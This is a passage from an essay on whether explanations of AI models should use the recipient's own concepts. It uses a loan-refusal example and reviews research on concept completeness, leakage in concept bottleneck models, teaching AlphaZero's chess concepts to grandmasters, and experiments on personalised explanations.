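The sentence "you owe too much for what you earn" is clear and true of the model, but it covers only 1.2 of the 2.7 points the loan applicant lost. It therefore leads the applicant to expect, wrongly, that paying off the debt would be enough.

The bank could repair this explanation by adding the other two factors, which are both easy to put into words. The objection to the third premise is that such a repair is often impossible. Some of a model's real reasons may have no counterpart among the recipient's concepts, and the recipient can't tell from a familiar explanation that anything is missing.

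### How much of a decision a set of concepts covers

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure what is missing. Their completeness score compares the best accuracy anyone could reach from the concepts alone with the accuracy of the full model:

*completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)*

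For a neural network, a small second network learns to turn the concept scores back into the model's internal activations, and the rest of the model then finishes the prediction. The result is scored from 0, meaning the concepts are no better than guessing, to 1, meaning they are enough to match the model's accuracy.

The loan model is small enough to work out by hand. Each of the three penalties either applies or doesn't, so there are eight kinds of applicant. Suppose all eight are equally common and the aim is to predict the bank's own decisions. The full model is then right 100% of the time, and a coin toss is right 50% of the time.

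| What a person knows about each applicant | Decisions they can predict | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 7 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Debt and recent accounts | 7 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Recent accounts and district | 5 of 8 | 0.25 |
| All three | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The explanation based on debt does well by this measure. It is wrong only for someone with no debt, several recent accounts and a home in a district where many people default. The applicant will fit that description after paying off the debt. An explanation can therefore be right about most decisions and still be wrong for the person who receives it.

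Learning about the recent accounts as well doesn't raise the score, because without the debt, recent accounts lead to a refusal only in combination with the district. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of yes-or-no concepts are present. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess, so their knowledge has a completeness of 0.

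Yeh and colleagues also point out that ten concepts can each matter a great deal to a model and together still fall far short of explaining it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users whose concepts score too low should label more concepts. This helps only if users have, or can get, a concept for what is missing.

### Three kinds of misfit

An applicant may have no concept for one of the factors, as with "default rate". This is the easiest misfit to deal with if the explainer notices it. The method that Sreedharan and colleagues tested on video games reports when its list of concepts can't account for a failed move. It can also withhold any explanation whose estimated probability of being right is too low, because a system that takes its concepts from its users could easily confirm what they already believe.

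A person's word and the model's feature can also pick out different cases. Suppose the applicant spreads the debt over twice as many years and roughly halves the monthly payment. The applicant judges debt by what they can pay each month, and by that standard they no longer owe too much. If the model divides total debt by income, the ratio is the same as before, and the model still subtracts 1.2. In the terms of Popowski and colleagues, the concept is not aligned. This misfit is harder to notice than a missing concept because the applicant and the explanation use the same words.

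Finally, a person's concept may refer to nothing the model used. Suppose an applicant who believes in astrology is a Leo and thinks Leos are reckless with money. The bank's user model could record this correctly, and "The bank refused you because Leos overspend" would then fit the applicant's beliefs. The explanation would still be false, because the decision model does not use date of birth. Moving the applicant's birthday from August to November leaves the total at −1.7.

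The bank might try a looser translation, such as "your finances look like a Leo's". This applicant would learn something true about debt from that, but the wording would also suggest that the bank refuses other Leos and that the applicant can do nothing about the refusal.

A good reply to the astrology case is that the third premise requires only some of a person's concepts to fit, and people hold many more concepts than those in their favourite theory. Anyone who thinks that Leos overspend must already know what overspending is, so the bank can talk about spending and debt directly. The bank can even use the astrological concept honestly by saying "your star sign played no part". This is true, the applicant understands it, and it rules out the mistake they were about to make.

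### Concepts that carry hidden information

The bank could instead try to make the astrological explanation true by building a concept bottleneck model that bases its decisions only on scores for the twelve star signs. Such a model might predict defaults fairly well, for reasons that have nothing to do with astrology.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from a standard collection and trained a bottleneck model to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Neither concept was true of any image, so the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

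This happened because the concept scores were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A probability depends on how close an image comes to counting as a 4, so two digits that are clearly not 4s can still get slightly different scores. The second stage of the model learned to use these differences. Researchers call this leakage because information that doesn't belong to the named concepts gets through the bottleneck. In further tests, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even random concepts with no real-life meaning leaked this way.

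The same thing could happen with star signs. A network that predicts someone's sign from their loan file will give every sign a probability of about 1 in 12, but the exact figure may vary slightly with the person's debts. The second stage could use that variation to decide on the loan. The bank could then correctly report that the "Leo" score led to the refusal, even though that score reflected the person's debts rather than their star sign.

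*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* had already found that concept scores contained extra information. It attributed this to training both stages together, which rewards the first stage for passing on anything that helps the final answer. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the first stage by itself in the digit experiment, but the concept scores still contained extra information.

They also tested what happens when a relevant concept is missing, as the district might be. The right answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the bottleneck had scores for only two. They measured success by the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing. An ordinary network given the true values of the two facts reached 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, because its two scores also contained information about the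 third fact. One of the named concepts also looked more important than it was.

If a bank's model scored only debt and recent accounts, information about an applicant's district could likewise leak into the "recent accounts" score. The applicant might then read that they had opened too many accounts, even though someone with the same accounts in another district would have had a lower score for recent accounts.

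### Attempts to stop leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information the scores give about the answer beyond what the yes-or-no values give. In the loan example, whether the debt and recent-accounts penalties apply determines the decision in three of the four combinations. For someone with recent accounts and no debt, the two decisions are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the scores also reveal the district, they remove that uncertainty, and the leakage is ¼ × 1 = 0.25 bits.

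The simplest repair is to round every score to yes or no. Whether this removes leakage depends partly on how leakage is defined. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats such models as free of leakage by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the digits than they expected.

Other repairs have had mixed results. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare, unnamed score to hold the missing fact, but it didn't reliably do so and sometimes held information about the other two. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that these models do learn to use the right parts of an image if the labels are accurate and the concepts don't always occur together. To apply this, a bank would need plenty of files that show debt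 without recent accounts, and plenty that show recent accounts without debt. A popular newer design represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, but this tends to make leakage worse, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model limited to them will often be inaccurate. The paper instead calls for "benign" leakage, in which the model keeps the extra information separate from the named concepts. During training, the developer fills in the true value of every concept and penalises the model if its final answer is still wrong. This teaches the model to respond properly when a person corrects a concept.

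Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on photographs of birds, with a model that had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. This model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model limited to the same 22 concepts. The two models detected the concepts about equally well and relied on nearly the same ones. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted items for each species.

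These are good reasons to prefer the more accurate model, but they don't make its explanations complete. The 500 unnamed values must affect many answers, since the model does so much better with them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful and that, when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. The second point is questionable, because a model that decides only from 22 concepts may decide badly, but a list of those concepts and their weights covers everything its final stage used.

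A bank has the same choice. It could drop the district from the loan model and explain every decision in terms of debt and accounts. Someone with recent accounts, no debt and a home in a high-default district would then score +0.1 and get the loan. If the district does help predict defaults, the bank will lose money on some of these loans. If the bank keeps the district but can't describe it, it should at least tell applicants that the explanation is partial.

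### When the explanation depends on the examples

Methods that look for concepts in a trained network need a probe dataset, a set of examples labelled with the concepts they contain. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two standard probe datasets and got very different results. The main concepts behind "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one dataset, but were a plaything and a road with the other. The explanation from the second dataset also treated "dog" as important for recognising a cornfield.

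The researchers also used each dataset to label 123 units inside the network, and 60 of them got very different labels. One unit was labeled "pool table" using the first dataset and "horse" using the second. When they used TCAV to find directions for 32 concepts, the average similarity between the two datasets' directions for the same concept was 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Similarly, if an applicant defined "people who pay their bills" by sorting imaginary files, a different set of files might produce a different explanation of the same refusal.

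The named concepts may also not be the model's real reasons. One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but each of these is harder for networks to learn than "bathroom" itself. A classifier that is better at recognizing bathrooms than toilets probably doesn't recognize a bathroom by first detecting the toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining an answer only with concepts that are easier to learn than the answer itself, and using a probe dataset similar to the model's training data.

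A further experiment, with 125 people recruited online, tested how many concepts people can handle. Participants saw images with explanations for four possible answers and had to say which answer the model had given. Those who got concept explanations marked which concepts they saw in each image, and the interface added up the score for each answer. A separate group saw example images instead of concepts.

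| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people spotted | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | Not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The predictions in the concept rows are the answers that score highest given the concepts people marked. The study used only images for which marking that matched the dataset would have led to the model's answer, so the whole gap between about 64% and 100% came from people marking concepts differently from the dataset. Some people may have been hurrying, but the result still shows how much their marking can differ even for ordinary words for visible things, such as "chair", and a concept like "owes too much" is vaguer.

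The study also shows that a longer list of concepts can account for more of a model's decisions, but people spot a smaller share of the concepts and take longer to do so. When the researchers asked people to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64, though some of the methods in the study use hundreds.

### Teaching people a concept from AlphaZero

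If a person has no concept that fits, the explainer can try to teach one. The best evidence that this can work comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its concepts partly overlap with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. This gives some support to the third premise, but detecting a concept in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose a move.

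*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that people did not have. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of a position. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and searched for directions in the network's activation space along which the preferred continuation consistently had higher values. Each such direction was a candidate concept.

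They then filtered the candidates. To find out whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Another test removed 27.1% of the rest because they didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts from puzzles. Each first solved a set of puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

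| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king, which allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

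The study has no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. A strong player might also find AlphaZero's move for different reasons, so matching the move isn't quite the same as understanding AlphaZero. And because the researchers had discarded nearly all the candidate concepts, the study shows that people can learn some machine concepts, but not necessarily most of them.

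The researchers found the concepts hard to describe without oversimplifying them, so they gave the grandmasters examples instead of names or definitions. A player can learn a pattern this way but will have trouble discussing it with others.

### New words for people and models

Hewitt and colleagues propose solving this problem with new words. People coin words such as "doomscroll" for things they often refer to that would otherwise take a long description, and they can combine a new word with the words they already know. A new word is also a reminder not to assume too much. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept its own name because it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

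One objection is that new words will be unnecessary because larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems better than people at a task will probably widen the gap between human and model concepts. The chess research gives some support to both sides, since AlphaZero developed many human concepts and apparently some non-human ones.

The researchers create a word by adding one item to the language model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it, until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, they trained a word on the answers that Google's model Gemma rated best and worst, so the word stood for what Gemma itself rates as good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused on safety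 grounds. A person could learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly.

In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain a new word in English. They trained words for seven simple kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They then asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise its replies, and put the summary in the prompt in place of the word. On average, the new words moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples, and the summaries moved them 83% of the way. The first synonym the model suggested for each word moved them only 25% of the way.

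Some descriptions worked on the model but would mislead a person. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it to "give me a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the request also shortened the answers of a different Google model. No English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief". The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, an extreme case of words that mean different things to a person and a model. The mismatch would be easy to miss if the word sounded more sensible.

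A description can also pass this test without being accurate. The summary for the "wrong answer" word was an instruction to reply with random characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. This produced even worse answers than the training examples had, but someone who read the summary would not have learned that the word simply meant "incorrect".

People's new words can also make models perform worse. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) reports earlier research in which replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved the quality of machine translation on average. None of these experiments tested whether learning a model's new words helps people predict its behaviour, as an explanation would need to do.

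### What a new concept costs the recipient

The loan applicant can learn the missing concept in the few seconds it takes to read "Many borrowers in your district fail to repay." Together with the recent accounts, this sentence corrects the applicant's prediction about paying off the debt. The applicant doesn't need the term "default rate" or the size of the penalty. Even someone who will deal with the bank only once should get at least this explanation.

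People may also be more willing to read a fuller explanation than designers expect. Sreedharan and colleagues showed 20 students two explanations of why a move in a video game had failed. The shorter one only pointed out the move that failed, while the longer one named the condition that the move required. Nineteen of the 20 preferred the longer one, although their preference does not show that they understood it better.

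If learning the concept meant working through several difficult examples, as it did in chess, hardly any applicants would make the effort. The bank could then describe the consequence without using the concept. It could say, "Paying off the debt would not be enough by itself. The other reasons involve a pattern that we can't describe in everyday terms." The applicant would make the right prediction but could not check the pattern or object to it. An American lender could hardly give only this explanation, since it has to state its actual reasons.

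The balance is different for a loan officer who works with the model every day. In Kieras and Bovair's experiment, the time people saved by knowing how the control panel worked would have made up for the time spent on the lesson after 15 procedures. A loan officer might see 15 files in a day or two. The officer also needs to be right about all eight kinds of applicant, while the applicant mainly needs to be right about one.

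Specialists are usually easier to teach as well. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because AlphaZero's ideas were most likely to be just beyond what they already knew. But expertise can also make learning harder. The grandmasters missed some of AlphaZero's moves because these broke principles that serve human players well, such as not trading a queen for less valuable pieces. A loan officer with twenty years of experience might similarly struggle to accept that the model treats a familiar kind of borrower differently.

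Many recipients fall between the applicant and the officer. The same model may grade a diabetes patient's eye scans every year for decades. Learning what an aneurysm looks like on the scan would be a lot to ask of the patient at the first appointment, but could be worth the effort by the third.

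## What experiments show when understanding is tested

The fourth premise is that people understand a model better from an explanation in their own concepts than from a standard one. Several experiments have tested personalised explanations by having people use what they learned, for example to spot bad advice or judge an unfamiliar product. Some found a benefit, others found none, and in one the personalised explanations led to worse judgments.

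### What would count as proof

Suppose a bank writes two explanations for each loan refusal, both covering the debt, the recent accounts and the district. One uses everyday words, such as "many borrowers in your district fail to repay", and the other uses the bank's terms, such as "high district default rate". The bank gives each version to half of a group of applicants and half of a group of loan officers. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on the same 20 altered files. The invented scores below illustrate two possible results.

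| Group | Everyday words | Bank's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Result A, applicants | 80% | 60% |
| Result A, loan officers | 85% | 95% |
| Result B, applicants | 80% | 60% |
| Result B, loan officers | 95% | 85% |

Only result A is evidence for fitting the concepts to the person. In result B the everyday version is better for both groups, so the bank could give it to everyone and would not need a user model. The applicants' scores are the same in both results, so a study of applicants alone would seem to support personalisation in either case.

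Psychologists call a pattern like result A a crossover interaction. In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) required this pattern as proof that adapting teaching to the learner works. Researchers must divide people into groups, randomly assign the members of each group to one of at least two methods, and give everyone the same test. The best method for one group must then differ from the best method for another. The conclusion holds even if one group does better overall, as the loan officers do here.

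Pashler and colleagues concede that sorting people might also be worthwhile if a method helped one group and made no difference to the other. This could apply to the bank if the everyday version helped applicants but took everyone much longer to read.

Establishing a crossover takes many people because it is a difference between two differences. In result A, everyday words add 20 points for the applicants and subtract 10 for the loan officers. With the same total number of people, the margin of error is about twice as large as in a simple comparison of two explanations, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about four times as many people. Most experiments on personalised explanations have had fewer than 100 participants.

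### Preferences and prior knowledge

Pashler and colleagues developed their standard to judge learning styles, the theory that people learn best when teaching suits their personal style. For example, a "visual learner" should learn more from pictures than from text. People do have such preferences, and their questionnaire answers about them are fairly stable.

In one study from the review, Massa and Mayer gave students a computer lesson on electronics with extra help in words or pictures. Students who said they preferred pictures tended to choose them. But students who received the kind of help they preferred did no better on the test, even though the researchers tried nearly 20 measures for telling verbal learners from visual ones.

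Among thousands of publications on learning styles, Pashler and colleagues found just one study with even arguable evidence of a crossover. It came from about a third of the study's students, after the researchers dropped some unusual scores without explaining why. Pashler and colleagues also warned that many versions of the theory remained untested. More recently, Hattie and O'Leary reviewed 17 meta-analyses and put the benefit of matching at 0.04 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, according to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025). Some estimates are closer to 0.3, but even then only about a quarter of the outcomes show a crossover.

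When an applicant asks for everyday words or rates them higher, the bank learns very little about which version the applicant would understand better.

What people already know is a better guide. Teachers have long noticed that a method that helps beginners can be useless or even harmful for people who know the subject. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes how the more effective method becomes the less effective one as learners gain expertise in a specific task. The usual explanation is that working memory is limited, so the extra guidance beginners need takes up the attention of more advanced learners, who could do without it.

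Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a meta-analysis of this effect by Tetzlaff and others, covering 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. The article concludes that teachers should give beginners relatively more structure and experts relatively less.

Expertise reversal is a much better precedent for own-concept explanations than learning styles are, because both it and the choice of concepts depend on what a person knows. It also makes result A plausible. A loan officer who reads "many borrowers in your district fail to repay" may have to translate that back into a default rate before using it. But the meta-analysis compared lessons that gave more or less support, not lessons that used different vocabularies, and learning a school subject differs from working out how a model makes decisions.

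### Cameras and films

In 2012, Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, reported four experiments on whether personalised explanations help people judge films and cameras. People first said which features mattered most to them, such as a film's actors or a camera's zoom, and for films they also named their favourite actors and directors. The program then showed them items with one of three kinds of explanation:

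- **A general fact**, such as whether the film was in the top 100 of the Internet Movie Database.
- **Standard features**, which the program chose without regard to the person. For cameras, these were always price, brand and type.
- **Personalised features**, which the person had called most important.

After the explanation, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they would like the item. They then learned more about it and rated it again. If someone gave a film 6 after the explanation and 4 after watching it, the gap was 2 points. A small gap meant the explanation had given the person an accurate idea of the item. People could also decline to give a rating.

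| Experiment | People | How they learned more | General fact | Standard features | Personalised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first | 46 | Reading reviews | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Films, second | 33 | Reading reviews | No usable result | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Cameras | 47 | Reading reviews | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Short films | 48 | Watching | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 |

The standard features did better in the two film experiments with reviews, but the differences were not statistically significant. The difference was significant for cameras, where people who read about the features they cared about ended up further from their later, better-informed ratings than people who read about price, brand and type.

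The same people liked the personalised camera explanations more, rating them 3.27 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.38 for the standard ones. Personalisation also made them more willing to judge a camera. They declined only 1.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% with standard explanations, but the judgements they gave were less accurate.

Leaving out the people who declined could make the standard explanations look better than they are, since the hardest cases may be missing, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The missing ratings would have needed an average gap of about 5.6 points, out of a possible 6, to raise the standard group's average gap from 1.14 to 1.88.

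A more serious problem is that people based their second ratings on customer reviews, and 326 of the 370 customer ratings for these cameras were good. The second ratings may partly reflect the reviewers' enthusiasm. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore had people watch short films in the last experiment. This time the personalised and standard features did about equally well, with gaps of 1.69 and 1.78, and the general fact did best.

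Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that the choice of films weakened the personalised explanations. Many of the films were animations, so the explanations named voice actors whom people did not recognise. They also point out that their measure favours explanations that leave people without a strong opinion. A rating of 4, the middle of the scale, can be wrong by at most 3 points, while a rating of 1 or 7 can be wrong by 6. This probably made the general-fact explanation look better, since it led to many middling ratings and the most refusals to judge.

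They think personalised explanations have the opposite effect and lead people to expect too much. A person who reads that a film stars their favourite actor may expect to love it, then find that the actor has only a small part. This is plausible for films but fits the camera result poorly. On average, people in the personalised camera group raised their ratings by 1.08 points after reading the reviews, so they had been too pessimistic. Perhaps a detail such as a modest zoom had put them off a camera that reviewers thought was good.

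These experiments are only indirect evidence about the fourth premise. Personalisation affected which facts the explanations included, but the concepts stayed the same. The explanations also described the items, whereas the premise is about understanding a model. The program had picked the items at random, so there was no recommendation to explain.

These results are still a useful warning, because people had entered their own preferences, so the user model was about as accurate as it could be. Knowing what people cared about was not enough to work out what they needed to know. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008), a fuller account of the first experiment, reports that three quarters of the people who got personalised explanations had chosen actors as the most important feature. Yet an actor's name gives little indication of how good a film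 is.

### Hints that students tend to ignore

The clearest success comes from the tutoring program that Conati and colleagues studied, which can explain its hints to students. In an earlier experiment with the program, students low in conscientiousness (a personality trait that involves self-discipline) learned more when the hints came with explanations, while highly conscientious students learned more without them.

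Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, recruited students who were low in conscientiousness and did not much enjoy demanding mental work. Such students could benefit from the explanations but tended not to open them. For 20 students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If a student tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. The other 16 students had to click a button to see an explanation.

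All the students took a test before and after using the program. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved. A student who went from 40 to 82 out of 100, for example, gained 42 of the remaining 60 points, or 0.7. The personalised group averaged 0.7, compared with 0.2 for the others.

The gap between the groups is almost three standard deviations, extraordinarily large for a window that opens by itself. The study had 36 students, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the gap. The direction is easier to believe, because only 7 of the 16 students in the comparison group ever opened an explanation. Students in the personalised group looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with about 7 seconds for the others. The message did little, since 7 of the 10 students who saw it closed the explanation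 anyway.

Personalisation worked here by getting students to read the explanations. The program did not change the content of the explanations, so the experiment does not show whether familiar concepts make an explanation clearer. Students in the personalised group rated their understanding of the hints higher, but the test covered the algorithm they were learning, and nobody tested whether they knew why the program had chosen those hints.

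The researchers also did not give the new version to highly conscientious students. The earlier crossover suggests that it would have hindered them, but since they were not tested, the automatic window may simply be a better design for everyone.

Bahel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hostetter and others that did change the content. A tutoring program for probability made suggestions, such as solving the next exercise alone or with its help, and gave a one-sentence reason for each that depended on whether the student mainly wanted to learn or to finish quickly. Students learned more with these personalised reasons. This is closer to what the bank would do, but the program chose an argument that would appeal to the student, and a good argument for following advice need not reflect how the program arrived at it.

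### How much people's traits matter

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested 149 people and found little sign that personality or age strongly affected how well they understood explanations. If there were such an effect, an explainer could use these traits to choose a version for each person.

Participants spent 20 minutes checking a program that labelled internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. The explanation for each comment was a chart of the ten words that mattered most and their weights. In one comment, a single insult had a weight of 0.829, and the next word had 0.030. Participants then answered 12 questions, worth up to 15 points in total, about how the program and its interface worked, such as what it would predict for given words.

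Nimmo and colleagues tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted how well people did. Only age and openness, meaning curiosity about new ideas, did. Scores were about 0.65 points lower for each additional ten years of age, and more open people also scored somewhat lower. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers conclude that ordinary users may be much more alike than different, and they question whether personalising explanations by such fine-grained traits is worthwhile.

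The study also found practically no relationship between how well participants felt they understood and how well they did when tested (a correlation of 0.014). If the bank asked applicants whether they had understood, their answers might not show whether they had.

However, everyone in this study saw the same kind of explanation, so it could not have found a crossover. If half of the participants would have done better with examples than with word weights, a trait that identified them might have been very useful for choosing explanations, even if it had no connection with scores on word weights. Similarly, older people scored lower with this explanation, but they might have scored lower with every other kind too.

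The researchers also did not measure which concepts people had. Their closest measure was people's rating of their own experience with AI from 0 to 10, and nobody chose a number above 6. Readers can infer little from such a narrow range about how a loan applicant differs from a loan officer.

Skill at the task may matter more than personality. Bahel and colleagues cite a study by Schaffer and others in which explanations of an AI's suggestions in a decision game helped only people who were not good at the game. This resembles the expertise reversal effect and suggests that an explainer should assess people's skill before their personality.

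### Choosing between what people like and what works

An explainer that watches people perform a task can find out which explanations they like and also which ones help them. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, built a system that uses both. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained why, in one of three formats:

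- a sentence
- a picture of the street with the important parts highlighted
- a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted

About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanation for a wrong suggestion included an irrelevant factor, such as the weather, and participants had learned to watch for such factors. The main measure was how often people accepted wrong suggestions, which is a form of overreliance.

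In a first study with 30 people, sentences were the most popular format, and people accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with pictures. Decision trees were slow to read and unpopular, but after making a mistake, people using them were less likely to make another straight away. People did not perform better with the format they preferred, which Massa and Mayer had also found with words and pictures.

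The second study, with 60 people, tested the new system. It counted how often each person disliked a format and how often they made mistakes with it. From these counts it worked out two probabilities for each format, one based on preference and one based on performance, and combined them:

*chance of showing a format = λ × preference probability + (1 − λ) × performance probability*

The weight λ depended on where the system expected the person to turn next, so that preference counted more when the person was likely to turn correctly and little was at stake, and performance counted more when a mistake was likely. Suppose someone dislikes decision trees but makes few mistakes with them, so that trees have a preference probability of 0.1 and a performance probability of 0.6. If the system predicts an 80% chance that the person will take the right turn, λ is 0.8, and the chance of showing a tree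 is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. If it predicts an 80% chance of a particular wrong turn, λ is 0.2, and the chance of showing a tree rises to 50%.

Each person used the balanced system and one alternative. People accepted wrong advice less often with the balanced system than with formats chosen at random or only by preference. They took more unnecessary steps with the preference-only system, but gave it better feedback while driving. Afterwards, they tended to think the balanced system had suited their preferences better, though that difference was not clear-cut.

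Personalisation helped in this experiment, but the balanced system did not clearly outperform one that gave everyone sentences. Silva and colleagues see this as an advantage, because their system did about as well as the best format without anyone having to identify that format in advance. That would be useful in a new setting. But the comparison probably involved only about 15 people, too few to show that the two approaches are equally good. If giving everyone sentences does work as well, the result looks like result B in the bank example, where one good explanation makes sorting people unnecessary.

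In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) used an earlier version of the driving task and drew the stronger conclusion that personalisation is crucial. Five of their 17 participants did best with a format other than sentences, and some did worst with the format they liked most.

The second finding is a good reason to distrust preferences. The first is weaker than it looks, because each person completed only three tasks with each of the three formats, so some people will do best with an inferior format by luck. The evidence would be much stronger if people were retested a few days later and still did best with the same format.

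The driving studies also personalised only the format of explanations. Researchers wrote the explanations in advance and chose the terms used in each format. Tambwekar and colleagues leave to later work the question of rewording an explanation to suit a person's expectations.

### What the experiments changed

None of these experiments varied the recipient's concepts alone while keeping the facts, length and format the same. The tests of I-CEE and Personalized Policy Summarization changed which examples people saw, and the two kinds of explanation in Sreedharan and colleagues' Sokoban experiment contained different information. Vasileiou and Yeoh's experiment with Greek letters came closest but relied on people's ratings.

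Rong and colleagues also had no group of people who received an explanation matched to somebody else. They made that comparison only with simulated people.

Language models should make a proper test easier to run. Researchers could instruct a model to write two versions with the same facts and about the same length, rather than letting it rewrite freely as in *Mind the Prompt*. They could then check both versions by hand and give each one to both groups. Real people would still have to take the test, because the models that Ma and colleagues studied overestimated how well patients understood their discharge notes. A model playing a loan applicant might similarly rate both versions as perfectly clear.

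The table summarises the experiments that measured performance.

| Experiment | What was personalised | Comparison | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tintarev and Masthoff, cameras | Choice of facts | Same three features for everyone | Judge a camera before reading reviews | Worse |
| Tintarev and Masthoff, films with reviews | Choice of facts | Features chosen without regard to the person | Judge a film before reading reviews | No clear difference |
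| Tintarev and Masthoff, short films | Choice of facts | Features chosen without regard to the person | Judge a film before watching it | No clear difference |
| Bahel and colleagues | Delivery | Same explanations at the click of a button | Take a test on an algorithm | Better |
| Nimmo and colleagues | Nothing | People with different traits | Answer questions about a classifier | Only age and openness mattered |
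| Silva and colleagues | Format | Random formats, or preferred formats | Reject wrong advice | Better |
| Silva and colleagues | Format | Sentences for everyone | Reject wrong advice | No clear difference |
| Rong and colleagues | Choice of examples, for one simulated user | Examples from Bayesian Teaching | Predict a classifier's answers | Better for road signs, similar for birds |
| Qian and colleagues | Choice of examples | Examples that ignored the person's answers | Rank a robot's priorities | Better |
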